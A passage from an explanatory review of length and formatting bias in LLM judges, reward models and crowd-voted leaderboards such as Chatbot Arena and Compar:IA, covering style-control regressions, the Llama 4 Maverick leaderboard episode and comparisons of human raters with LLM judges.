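| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
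| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Overall, markdown's win rate ranged from 55% with GPT-4o as judge to 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik concludes that formatting swayed every judge more than padding did. This holds for four of them, but Llama's score for padding, +0.44, was slightly higher than its score for formatting.

Each topic score is based on only ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little, but the difference between creative writing and the other topics is large. Claude chose markdown in every maths comparison and had no overall preference in creative writing. A judge that simply rewarded markdown should have preferred it in stories too. Soumik suggests that headings, lists and code blocks may make technical answers easier to read, and that the judges may be responding to that. The judges may instead have learned from their training data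 which kinds of answer usually contain markdown, and prefer the usual format. Both explanations predict the same scores, so only a test on readers could separate them.

Prompting the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the markdown score from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same prompt had raised Claude's score for padded answers, so anyone using it to reduce formatting bias should also check its effect on length bias.

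### Two annotators and thirty pairs

Soumik's case that the preference is bias depends on the small human check, in which annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges. The two annotators were a volunteer and Soumik, the study's only author, who knew which result would support the argument. Soumik randomised the order of the pairs and the side on which each version appeared, but the annotators could still see which version had headings. Soumik reasonably excluded the responses of a third person, who chose the first answer in all 30 pairs.

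The remaining two chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs. Two people with those rates would agree on 50% by chance. Soumik takes this to mean the choice is ambiguous for human readers. The two may also have had different but consistent tastes, or one may have chosen carelessly, and thirty pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points for the human rate. That margin treats the 60 choices as independent and doesn't account for differences between annotators. Another two annotators might have averaged 45% or 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 97% would still be well above that of most plausible panels, but Llama's 73% might not be.

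How ties are counted also affects the comparison. The annotators recorded no ties, but Llama chose markdown in 73% of the pairs, prose in 3%, and a tie in the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, Llama's markdown rate rises to 85% and its gap from the annotators grows from 17 to 28 points. GPT-4o's rate becomes 57%, the same as the annotators'.

The annotators and the judges also answered different questions. The annotators picked the answer they would rather read and use, while the judges were given a minimal prompt to reach a verdict. Soumik also doesn't break down the human choices by topic. If people prefer markdown for maths and prose for stories, the overall rate of 57% could hide a pattern similar to the judges'.

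The judges' verdicts are public, so other researchers can recheck them. The human half of the comparison needs a larger panel with no stake in the result. Until then, it is weak evidence for anything beyond a large gap in the two Gemini models and perhaps Claude.

### Rendered formatting and raw symbols

*MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use markdown, describes the rendered headings and bold text that people see on a chat website. An LLM judge that receives the answer as text gets a hash sign before each heading and two asterisks on either side of each bold phrase instead.

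Soumik's annotators saw rendered headings, bullets and bold text, but the judges received the answers as text through APIs, so they must have seen the raw formatting symbols. Soumik nevertheless writes that what the annotators saw exactly matched what the judges saw. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they presented the pairs to GPT-4 Turbo. If they sent them as plain text, that judge also saw the raw symbols, whereas the Arena voters in their data used a chat website.

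The comparison is still useful despite the mismatch. If people will read the answer in a chat window that renders markdown, a judge is right to treat double asterisks as emphasis. In a text message or a plain-text email, the same asterisks are clutter. The judge has no information about the display unless the prompt describes it, so its preference for markdown may be right for one use and wrong for another, with the same win rate in both. Researchers could measure how much this matters by showing people the same pairs in rendered and raw form, and telling the judge which form the reader will see.

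In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the second until the researchers bolded parts of the first, and then it preferred the first. They treat this as formatting outweighing substance, because the second answer used more formal mathematical notation. But that notation consisted of typesetting commands, which are hard to read unless software converts them into equations, so the first answer may have been better for a reader who saw the commands.

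Raw markdown symbols also make the text longer for an LLM judge, although a person viewing the rendered page sees the same words. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a study of how prompt format affects model performance, lists of facts in markdown took about 1.26 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model processes) as the same lines without markup. The same facts in flowing prose took 1.22 times as many tokens as the plain lines, nearly as many as the markdown version. If Soumik's pairs are similar, markup length explains little of the judges' preference there. It could explain slightly more in Zhang and colleagues' pairs, although a few bold phrases add far less length than a heading for every entry.

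### Formatting against a better answer

When two answers have the same content, a tiny advantage can decide the verdict. Other experiments test whether formatting can outweigh a real difference in quality.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) presents correct and incorrect answers to the same questions in three styles: a concise summary, detailed plain text, and detailed markdown. A reward model should score the correct answer higher whatever the style. On the "Hard" comparisons, in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 was right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

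The Hard score measures length and formatting together, so it is unclear how much of this is due to formatting. Only one of the three Hard pairings compares a correct plain answer with an incorrect markdown one. In the other two, the correct answer is the concise summary, which for chat questions averages 40 tokens, against more than 400 for the incorrect answer. The plain and markdown versions also differ in more than markup. For chat and code, the markdown versions have about 6% to 20% more tokens, which the symbols could account for. For maths they have over 40% more, and for safety questions they are more than twice as long, although Liu and colleagues' instruction was to remove the formatting without altering the content.

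The weakness has persisted in newer work. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a widely used preference dataset and tested it on the same benchmark. It was right 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style, 87.6% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style (the easy comparisons), and 42.4% when the incorrect one did (the Hard comparisons). They then reweighted the training pairs, using an estimate of each pair's effect on these scores, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on the Hard comparisons, fell to 73.6% on the easy ones, and barely changed at matched style. The model now depended less on style but was about as good at recognising correct answers as before. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that suppressing format-related features inside six reward models, without retraining them, raised their Hard accuracy by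 7.3 points on average.

For LLM judges, the closest equivalent comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They took pairs in which people had marked one answer as better, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one. Across 304 pairs, 41.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's originally correct verdicts became wrong after the change, compared with 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for o4-mini and 12.2% for Kimi K2. The figure was 61.9% for Auto-J, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge. Formatting misled Claude more often than any of the other 11 features in the benchmark, and about twice as often as length did. Length misled o4-mini more often than formatting did, at 30.5%.

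These rates probably overstate the net harm, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 features, Claude's verdict changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Zhou and colleagues don't give the wrong-to-right count for formatting alone. Altered wording may also have caused some of the changes. In their example of attractive formatting, the worse answer gains both a bold heading and the phrase "After careful calculation", which could persuade a judge by itself.

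A filter in the procedure probably pushes the rates the other way. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer that people had preferred, which removed 196 of the original 500 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown of the five judges in Soumik's experiment, so the discarded pairs may include those in which formatting was most persuasive.

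## What crowd votes show about length and formatting

Visitors to a public voting site choose between two models' unedited answers, so researchers have to estimate the role of length and formatting afterwards. They usually do this by adding a few variables to the Bradley-Terry regression that already produces the ratings.

### Adding style to the regression

The ordinary model predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds the differences between the two answers that the voter saw:

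$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)}}$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as length, headers, bold text or lists, and $\Delta_f$ is the amount by which answer A exceeds answer B on that feature. Researchers standardise these differences, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation. Each feature has one coefficient, $\gamma_f$, shared by all models. Increasing $\Delta_f$ by 1 multiplies A's odds of winning by $e^{\gamma_f}$.

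Each model keeps its own coefficient $\beta$, which now estimates how strong the model would be if both answers had the same length and formatting. The regression can estimate both kinds of coefficient because a model's answers vary in length and formatting from question to question. A model that tends to win with its long answers and lose with its short ones raises $\gamma$ for length, while a model that wins with both raises its own $\beta$.

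Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a difference of 0.405 in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and $\gamma$ for length is 0.249. The adjusted difference is then about 0.405 − 0.249 = 0.156, equivalent to a win rate of 54%. Which win rate better reflects the quality of A's answers depends on why longer answers win, which the regression can't establish.

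### Chatbot Arena in August 2024

Chatbot Arena introduced this method after some puzzling results. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high that the early figures "caused a bit of a stir", according to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) reran the ratings with four style features and reported the coefficients below.

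| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the regression, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%. That is about 43 points on the rating scale. A one-standard-deviation difference in lists raised the odds by 3%, and headers and bold text had even smaller effects.

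The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when the regression left out length. Long answers tend to contain lists, so without a length variable, the list coefficient includes part of the effect of length. By contrast, adding the markdown features lowered the length coefficient by only 7%. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the effects of markdown were "second order".

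Markdown looks more important than that in the rankings. Five models in the published table tied for sixth place before the correction and ranked from fourth to eighteenth after it. The table gives the overall ranks of those five and of Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
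| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adding markdown to a regression that already included length lowered GPT-4o-mini from eighth to eleventh and raised Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to tenth. A model's adjustment depends on the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the model's usual style and its rivals'. Even a small coefficient can therefore change the rank of a model whose style is very different, especially when several ratings are close.

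On the site's harder questions, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh, Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall after the full correction and rose one place on hard questions.

LMSYS describes the corrected coefficients as closer to a model's "intrinsic ability" but warns that the analysis is observational. It gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer shows its steps. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better, and the regression would attribute both effects on votes to length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown.

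### Emojis and tone

By April 2025 newer models had become chattier, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the regression. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The largest tone coefficient in size was −0.043, for negative replies. Neutral replies had −0.026, positive ones +0.015 and very positive ones +0.029. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004. Chen and colleagues had suspected that tone and emojis might influence votes as much as formatting and length do. In their results, tone mattered as much as markdown but much less than length, and emojis had almost no effect. When they dropped length and markdown from the regression, the coefficient for neutral replies grew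 by 79% and the one for very positive replies by 47%, so very positive replies were probably also longer or more formatted.

The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These rates don't account for which models wrote the replies or how long the replies were, so they overstate the effect of tone if the stronger models were also more positive. Very negative replies beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these wins came from visitors who had asked the chatbot to insult them and preferred the reply that followed that request better.

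With the new features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch post of 5 April, advertised that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Meta released a different version for download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard and that testers were getting noticeably worse results from Maverick outside LMArena.

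LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced on his blog. LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to add the downloadable version to the site. It wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its leaderboard policies.

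In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by AINews, a Meta spokesperson described the model as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LM Arena had no explicit rule against customised versions, and Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". The leaderboard included no notice that the result did not apply to the model readers could download.

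The Decoder found that the experimental model's answers in the released contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style control lowered the model from second to fifth. A few days later the downloadable version entered the leaderboard and ranked 32nd, although many nearby ratings were close together.

After style control, the experimental version was still 27 places above the downloadable one. If the two had differed only in length and markdown, and style control had removed exactly the effect of those features, they should have ranked close together. (The downloadable version's 32nd place seems to come from the ranking without style control, so the comparison is rough.) Meta's tuning may have changed things that style control doesn't measure, such as tone, or it may have made the answers more useful. The episode is good evidence that a developer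 can gain many places by tuning a model for voters, but much weaker evidence about formatting, because nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the two versions.

### 137,113 French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works for Compar:IA, had far more information about each answer. They used the site's July 2026 release, keeping only French votes in which the user had picked a winner and 116 models with at least 100 contests each, which left 137,113 votes. About 11% of the conversations had continued after the vote, so the researchers removed the later turns to measure only text the voter could have read before voting.

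They counted headers, lists, bold phrases, code blocks and emojis, and measured length in tokens. They also measured features of the language such as sentence length, readability and lexical diversity. A simple measure of diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so they also used MATTR, a moving average of the ratio over windows of 50 words, which hardly depends on text length.

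The table shows the change in a model's odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. All columns control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
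| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Lexical diversity (MATTR) | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column is based on 127,092 votes because some answers, usually ones that were too short, lacked a language measurement. The smaller set of votes doesn't explain why the figure for bold falls, since it was +20.4% on those same votes with formatting features only.

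Bold text and lexical diversity had the estimates that held up best under the researchers' checks. In an even contest, they are associated with a 52.6% and 53.9% chance of winning, respectively. Excluding capitalised words, a rough way of removing proper names, lowered the estimate for diversity only to +13.3%. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling this a preference for rich vocabulary, because answers that use specific technical terms also contain less repetition, so MATTR, the diversity measure, may partly measure how specific the content is. MATTR may also be low for padded answers of the kind that Zheng and colleagues constructed, although nobody has tested this on the French votes.

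The results also changed little when the researchers used only randomly chosen pairs of models, not pairs that users had picked. In the full regression, bold was +12.4% and diversity was +16.0%, though length fell to +5.0%. The release has no user identifiers, so the researchers couldn't check how many votes came from the same people. If a few regular visitors cast many of the votes, the true margins of error are wider than the published ones.

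Formatting and language together also predict individual votes rather poorly. The regression with model identities and formatting classified 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and all the language measures raised that to 64.2%.

### Why correlated features share credit

The estimate for bold falls from 27.0% to 11.0% when other features are added to the regression, with the same voters and answers. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and to have headers and lists. When bold is the only feature in the regression, its coefficient includes any advantage associated with those other features. When they are included, the coefficient reflects only the differences in bold that the answers' length and headers don't predict.

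If every answer had exactly one bold phrase per list item, the regression could attribute the whole effect to bold, the whole effect to lists, or any split between them, and its predictions would be identical. Real answers are less regular, but the more closely two features are correlated, the harder it is to separate their effects. The result for lists therefore doesn't prove that voters ignore them.

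The +8.3% for length understates the total association between length and winning, because the same regression includes the type-token ratio, with a coefficient of −26.3%. Longer answers almost automatically have lower ratios, and lower ratios go with more wins, so the ratio's coefficient absorbs part of the advantage of length. Suppose that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival also has a type-token ratio half a standard deviation lower. Its odds of winning rise by 8.3% for length and by a further 16.5% for the lower ratio, about 26% in all. The half is an invented figure, but any drop in the ratio would bring the total above 8.3%.

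That association is also much stronger for short answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues divided the contests by length, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones. The median answer had 691 tokens, so many visitors were already looking at several screens of text. Dubois and colleagues found a similar pattern with a GPT-4 judge, where shortening GPT-4 Turbo's answers hurt much more than lengthening them helped.

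### Comparing the two arenas

On Chatbot Arena, length has by far the largest coefficient, and bold's is negligible. On Compar:IA, bold has a larger coefficient than length. The two sets of coefficients are not on the same scale, so they don't show that French voters care about emphasis and Chatbot Arena's voters about length.

Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the plain difference, A minus B. LMSYS first divides the difference by the sum of the two values:

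$$\Delta_f \propto \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

On this scale, the difference between a 300-token answer and a 100-token one is 0.5, the same as between a 1,500-token answer and a 500-token one, even though the first gap is 200 tokens and the second is 1,000. LMSYS chose the relative measure because 20 extra tokens make a large difference to a 20-token answer and almost none to a 500-token one. The French results for short and long answers suggest this was a sensible choice for length.

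The relative measure works less well for markdown. One bold phrase against none gives a value of 1, the highest possible, and so do thirty against none, whereas the plain difference is thirty times as large in the second case. "One standard deviation more bold" therefore means something different on each site, and identical voters would produce different coefficients. The regressions also contain different variables, and the votes come from different years and models. The direction of the estimates can still be compared, and it is positive on both sites for length, headers, lists and bold, although the French estimate for lists is too close to zero to be much evidence once length and language are included.

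Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adds a third group of voters, the users of a chat service run by Scale AI, which supplies training data. These users occasionally see two answers side by side during their own conversations. Answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (Most of the remaining 13% were presumably ties.) These raw percentages also reflect any other advantages of the models that write long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models on the service, fell from first place to fourth when the ranking controlled for length, markdown and loading time.

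### Long conversations

Users of Compar:IA can vote after one exchange or carry on. They had sent a single message in 89% of the contests and two or more in the rest. When the regression included only formatting features, bold raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in single-message contests and by 7.4% in longer ones. This regression also capped extreme differences, so the pooled figure of 19.0% isn't an average of the two. Adding length and language to the regression reduced the effect of bold to 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of lexical diversity differed far less between the two groups, at 16.2% in single-message contests and 13.7% in longer ones.

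Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold text and headings matter more early in a conversation because voters can see them at a glance and, after reading only one answer from each model, have little else to judge by. As the conversation continues, voters would also learn which model follows instructions and accepts corrections, so the first impression would count for less. Voters notice vocabulary only by reading, which would explain why its association with votes hardly changes.

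However, users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or may have received two answers too similar to choose between. The way the features are measured could also contribute. The researchers combined each model's messages before counting, so the regression treats ten extra bold phrases the same whether they are all in one short answer or scattered over six long ones, where they would be much less conspicuous. But the same problem should weaken the estimates for lists and length, which fell only slightly, from 9.0% to 7.8% for lists and from 10.9% to 7.7% for length. Bold text in particular seems to matter less in longer conversations.

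### Which French rankings moved

Adjusting for formatting alone left most of the Compar:IA ranking intact. The correlation between the original and adjusted ratings was 0.985, and the two sets of ratings implied different winners in only 5.3% of contests. Some models still moved a long way. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

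With length and language added, the correlation fell to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places and GPT-5.3 gained 43. The public leaderboard applies its own style control by default. In late July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th there without the control and 1st with it. The leaderboard used more recent votes than the study and different rules, so the exact ranks aren't comparable, but when a model's position can differ by 46 places, its rank means little without a description of the adjustment.

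Adjusting for formatting lowered the ratings of nearly all models that formatted heavily and raised those of nearly all plainer ones. The correlation between a model's average formatting and its change in rating was −0.98. This doesn't establish whether the heavy formatters had been overrated, because the regression subtracts more from a model's rating the more it formats. The correlation would be much the same even if all the bold text had improved the answers.

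### Why model coefficients don't make the estimates causal

Including a coefficient for every model stops the general superiority of strong models from inflating $\gamma$, and this removed more than half of the apparent effect of bold. But $\beta$ is a single number for each model, so it can't account for a model being better on some questions than others. For example, two hypothetical models of equal strength might each write a full answer with key terms in bold when they know a subject, and two cautious lines with no formatting when they don't. Suppose voters ignore formatting and prefer the full answer to the cautious one 80% of the time. The regression would give both models the same $\beta$, leaving formatting as the only variable to explain the wins. Formatting would then appear to multiply the odds of winning by four, even though adding bold to the cautious answer would gain it no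 votes. Refusals would have the same effect in real data, because they are usually short and plain and often lose.

Scale AI's regression also included loading time, and users favoured answers that took longer to arrive. Hardly anyone enjoys waiting, but Scale AI suggests that users may take the delay as a sign of thought. It also allows that an unobserved factor may be responsible. For example, slow answers may have been better on some questions, since versions of Claude that reasoned before answering took longer and did better on difficult prompts. A positive coefficient for length could likewise reflect some other factor, so it doesn't show that users like long answers for their own sake.

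Liu (2026) tried to remove differences in quality in another way, using 140,000 conversations. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* dates them to April to July 2025. He predicted the winners of about 98,000 usable contests from 11 features of the text, without any information about its meaning or the models. Given one randomly chosen win and one randomly chosen loss, the predictions ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time. Word count was the strongest predictor, and a measure of flattery had no detectable effect.

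Liu then looked only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. The features still ranked wins and losses correctly 58.5% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected by chance. This is too weak to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, especially since two models with equal overall win rates can still write answers of very different quality to the same question. Liu also points out that the models' identities predicted these contests less well, at 53%, but that is expected because he chose pairs with similar win rates. His more useful result is that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in these contests, so much of the apparent advantage of long answers probably came from stronger models writing more.

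### Swayed voters or better answers

Two explanations fit the votes. Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes an unearned advantage. Or good answers may tend to be well presented, either because capable models organise their material or because organisation makes an answer easier to use. Style control would then remove part of the models' real quality from their scores.

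Some details favour the view that voters respond to usefulness. On Compar:IA, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests, as we would expect if people reward formatting where it is useful. The exception for bold was translation, where the estimate was −11.8%, but the margin of error included zero. These differences are only suggestive, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that they had not validated, and a third of the requests fitted no category. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. Such cues may well help chatbot users find the main point of an answer too.

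Other details fit better with voters rewarding appearance. The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects the researchers examined, from education to politics, and larger among the lowest-rated models (+20.3%) than among the highest-rated (+13.5%). The association was also weaker in long conversations, as it would be if voters relied on appearance until they knew more. This evidence isn't decisive, because bold text in a weak model's answers, for example, may be a sign that the model understood the question at all. Comparisons with independent capability benchmarks haven't settled the matter either.

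Zilinskas and colleagues propose that an arena randomly show voters the same content with or without its formatting, which would be easy for a website that already converts markdown into headings and bold text. If removing the formatting left the votes unchanged, the association in past votes would come from better answers that happened to be formatted. If the votes changed, formatting would have an effect of its own, which the researchers predict would be larger in single-turn contests. Finding out whether the formatting had misled voters or helped them would still require a test of what they had understood.

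## Human raters and LLM judges on the same answers

Visitors' votes aren't paired with an LLM judge's verdicts, so they can't show whether judges favour long answers more than people do. In other studies, people and LLM judges rated the same answers.

### When people choose the shorter answer

Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for length differed across three creative prompts. For a travel blog post and an email to a professor, the preference rose smoothly as the gap in word count grew. For a post comparing smartphones, the verdicts varied widely when the gap was small. A length correction fitted to one prompt could be wrong for another.

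They then compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's choices with the human labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant. These people favoured longer answers too. Both models usually agreed with the label when the person had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when the person had chosen the shorter one, because the models still tended to pick the longer.

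To put a number on this, Saito and colleagues borrowed the idea of accuracy parity from research on algorithmic fairness, where it means that a system is equally accurate for two groups. Here the two groups are the pairs in which the person chose the longer answer and the pairs in which the person chose the shorter one. The measure is the difference between the judge's error rates, counting every disagreement with the person as an error:

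$$V = P(\text{error} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

A positive value means the judge favors longer answers, relative to the labels. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 0.428. The invented counts below give a value close to GPT-4's.

| Person's choice | Pairs | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 600 | 510 | 90 | 15% |
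| Shorter answer | 400 | 208 | 192 | 48% |

The difference between the error rates is 0.33, about three times the judge's excess preference for longer answers. The judge chose the longer answer in 510 + 192 = 702 of the 1,000 pairs and the people did so in 600, an excess of about 10 percentage points.

The measure can also be above zero when a judge has no excess preference for length. Suppose that two people each choose the longer answer in 600 of the 1,000 pairs and disagree on 300. Because their totals are equal, they must disagree 150 times in each direction. If we treat the second person as the judge, the error rate is 150/400 = 37.5% where the first person chose the shorter answer and 150/600 = 25% where the first person chose the longer one. $V$ is therefore 0.125, which makes the second person look biased relative to the first even though both choose the longer answer equally often.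 A judge that disagreed with the first person on some pairs would have to choose the longer answer fewer than 600 times to get a $V$ of zero.

HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair, so nobody can use it to calculate $V$ for a second person. GPT-4's 0.328 is probably too large to come from this effect alone, but the effect may account for some of it. The comparison between the two judges is safer, because in the example ten points more disagreement would raise $V$ by only about 0.04. Lower accuracy would therefore probably not explain the whole gap of 0.10 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

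Saito and colleagues point out that the measure is also limited because it treats a five-word difference in length the same as a five-hundred-word difference. They recommend publishing the plot of agreement against length difference along with the number. They also stress that length isn't like race or gender in a fairness study, because a rater may have good reason to consider it.

### Answers with deliberate flaws

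*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compares raters' preference for length with how much the same raters care about factual accuracy and correct language, which makes the length preference easier to interpret. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge and common-sense questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained one or several factual errors, and some imitated a learner of English who made spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

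Pairing the 12 versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged all of them, with one crowd vote per comparison. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the subject of the question.

Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system that updates ratings after every contest. Every version starts at 1000, and a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated version, as on the arena leaderboards. The table covers the 100-word versions, except in the second row.

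| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The abstract reports that answers with factual errors were rated above short or ungrammatical ones. For major errors, this is true only of the crowd raters, who rated such answers a negligible 10 points above ungrammatical ones. The experts rated answers with major errors below both the short and the ungrammatical answers. GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated them below the short correct answers but above the ungrammatical ones.

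The results for minor errors, such as invented names and wrong numbers, match the abstract more closely. Both LLM judges rated a 100-word answer with several minor errors above a correct answer half as long, while the experts rated the two about equally. Wu and Aji also found cases in which GPT-4 mentioned major errors in its written reasons but still chose the longer answer.

The ratings imply that GPT-4 would choose the long correct answer over the short one about 90% of the time, Claude-1 about 82%, crowd raters 67% and experts 68%. GPT-4's preference was therefore 40 points above an even split, while the human raters' was 17 or 18 points above, a little under half as much. The short answers probably left out useful information, but all four groups rated the same answers.

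However, the LLM judges had stronger preferences about almost everything. GPT-4's ratings ranged from 582 to 1482 and the crowd's from 921 to 1091, partly because people called more ties. To adjust for this difference in scale, we can divide the points lost when an answer's length was halved by the points lost to major errors. For the crowd, these were 121 and 66, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 0.8 for Claude-1, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 0.5 for the experts. By this measure, the crowd gave length the most weight relative to accuracy, and GPT-4 was close to the experts.

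Both calculations are correct. The win rates matter when someone uses GPT-4's verdicts to rank models, because the full 90% affects the ranking, while the ratios help in deciding which rater to trust when a long answer contains mistakes.

The gap between the LLM judges and the human raters was far larger for grammar than for length. Grammatical mistakes lowered scores by 711 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 416 with Claude-1, compared with 76 for the crowd raters and 54 for the experts.

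The experts' figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their contests, against 880 for the other raters. Their ratings therefore had less chance to move away from 1000. In Wu and Aji's count of choices by length, the experts were the group least biased towards long answers. But averaging the gap between long and short versions over all six kinds of content gives 154 points for the experts and 93 for the crowd, so it is unclear which of the two groups cared more about length.

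The human raters also had little consensus for a judge to match. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, about the same as between GPT-4 and either group (0.11 and 0.09). GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51 with each other. Low agreement on single pairs doesn't invalidate the average preferences, but it means that which answer people preferred depended heavily on who was rating.

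### One verdict or three

Wu and Aji's prompt, like Zheng and colleagues', listed level of detail among the qualities to weigh. In a follow-up, they asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, querying GPT-4 separately for each.

When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, the long correct answer's lead over the short one shrank from 386 points to 42, equivalent to a 56% win rate. GPT-4 also reversed its earlier order by rating the short correct answer (1158) well above the long one with several minor errors (993). Most of its preference for length now showed up in its helpfulness judgments, where the long answer led by 375 points.

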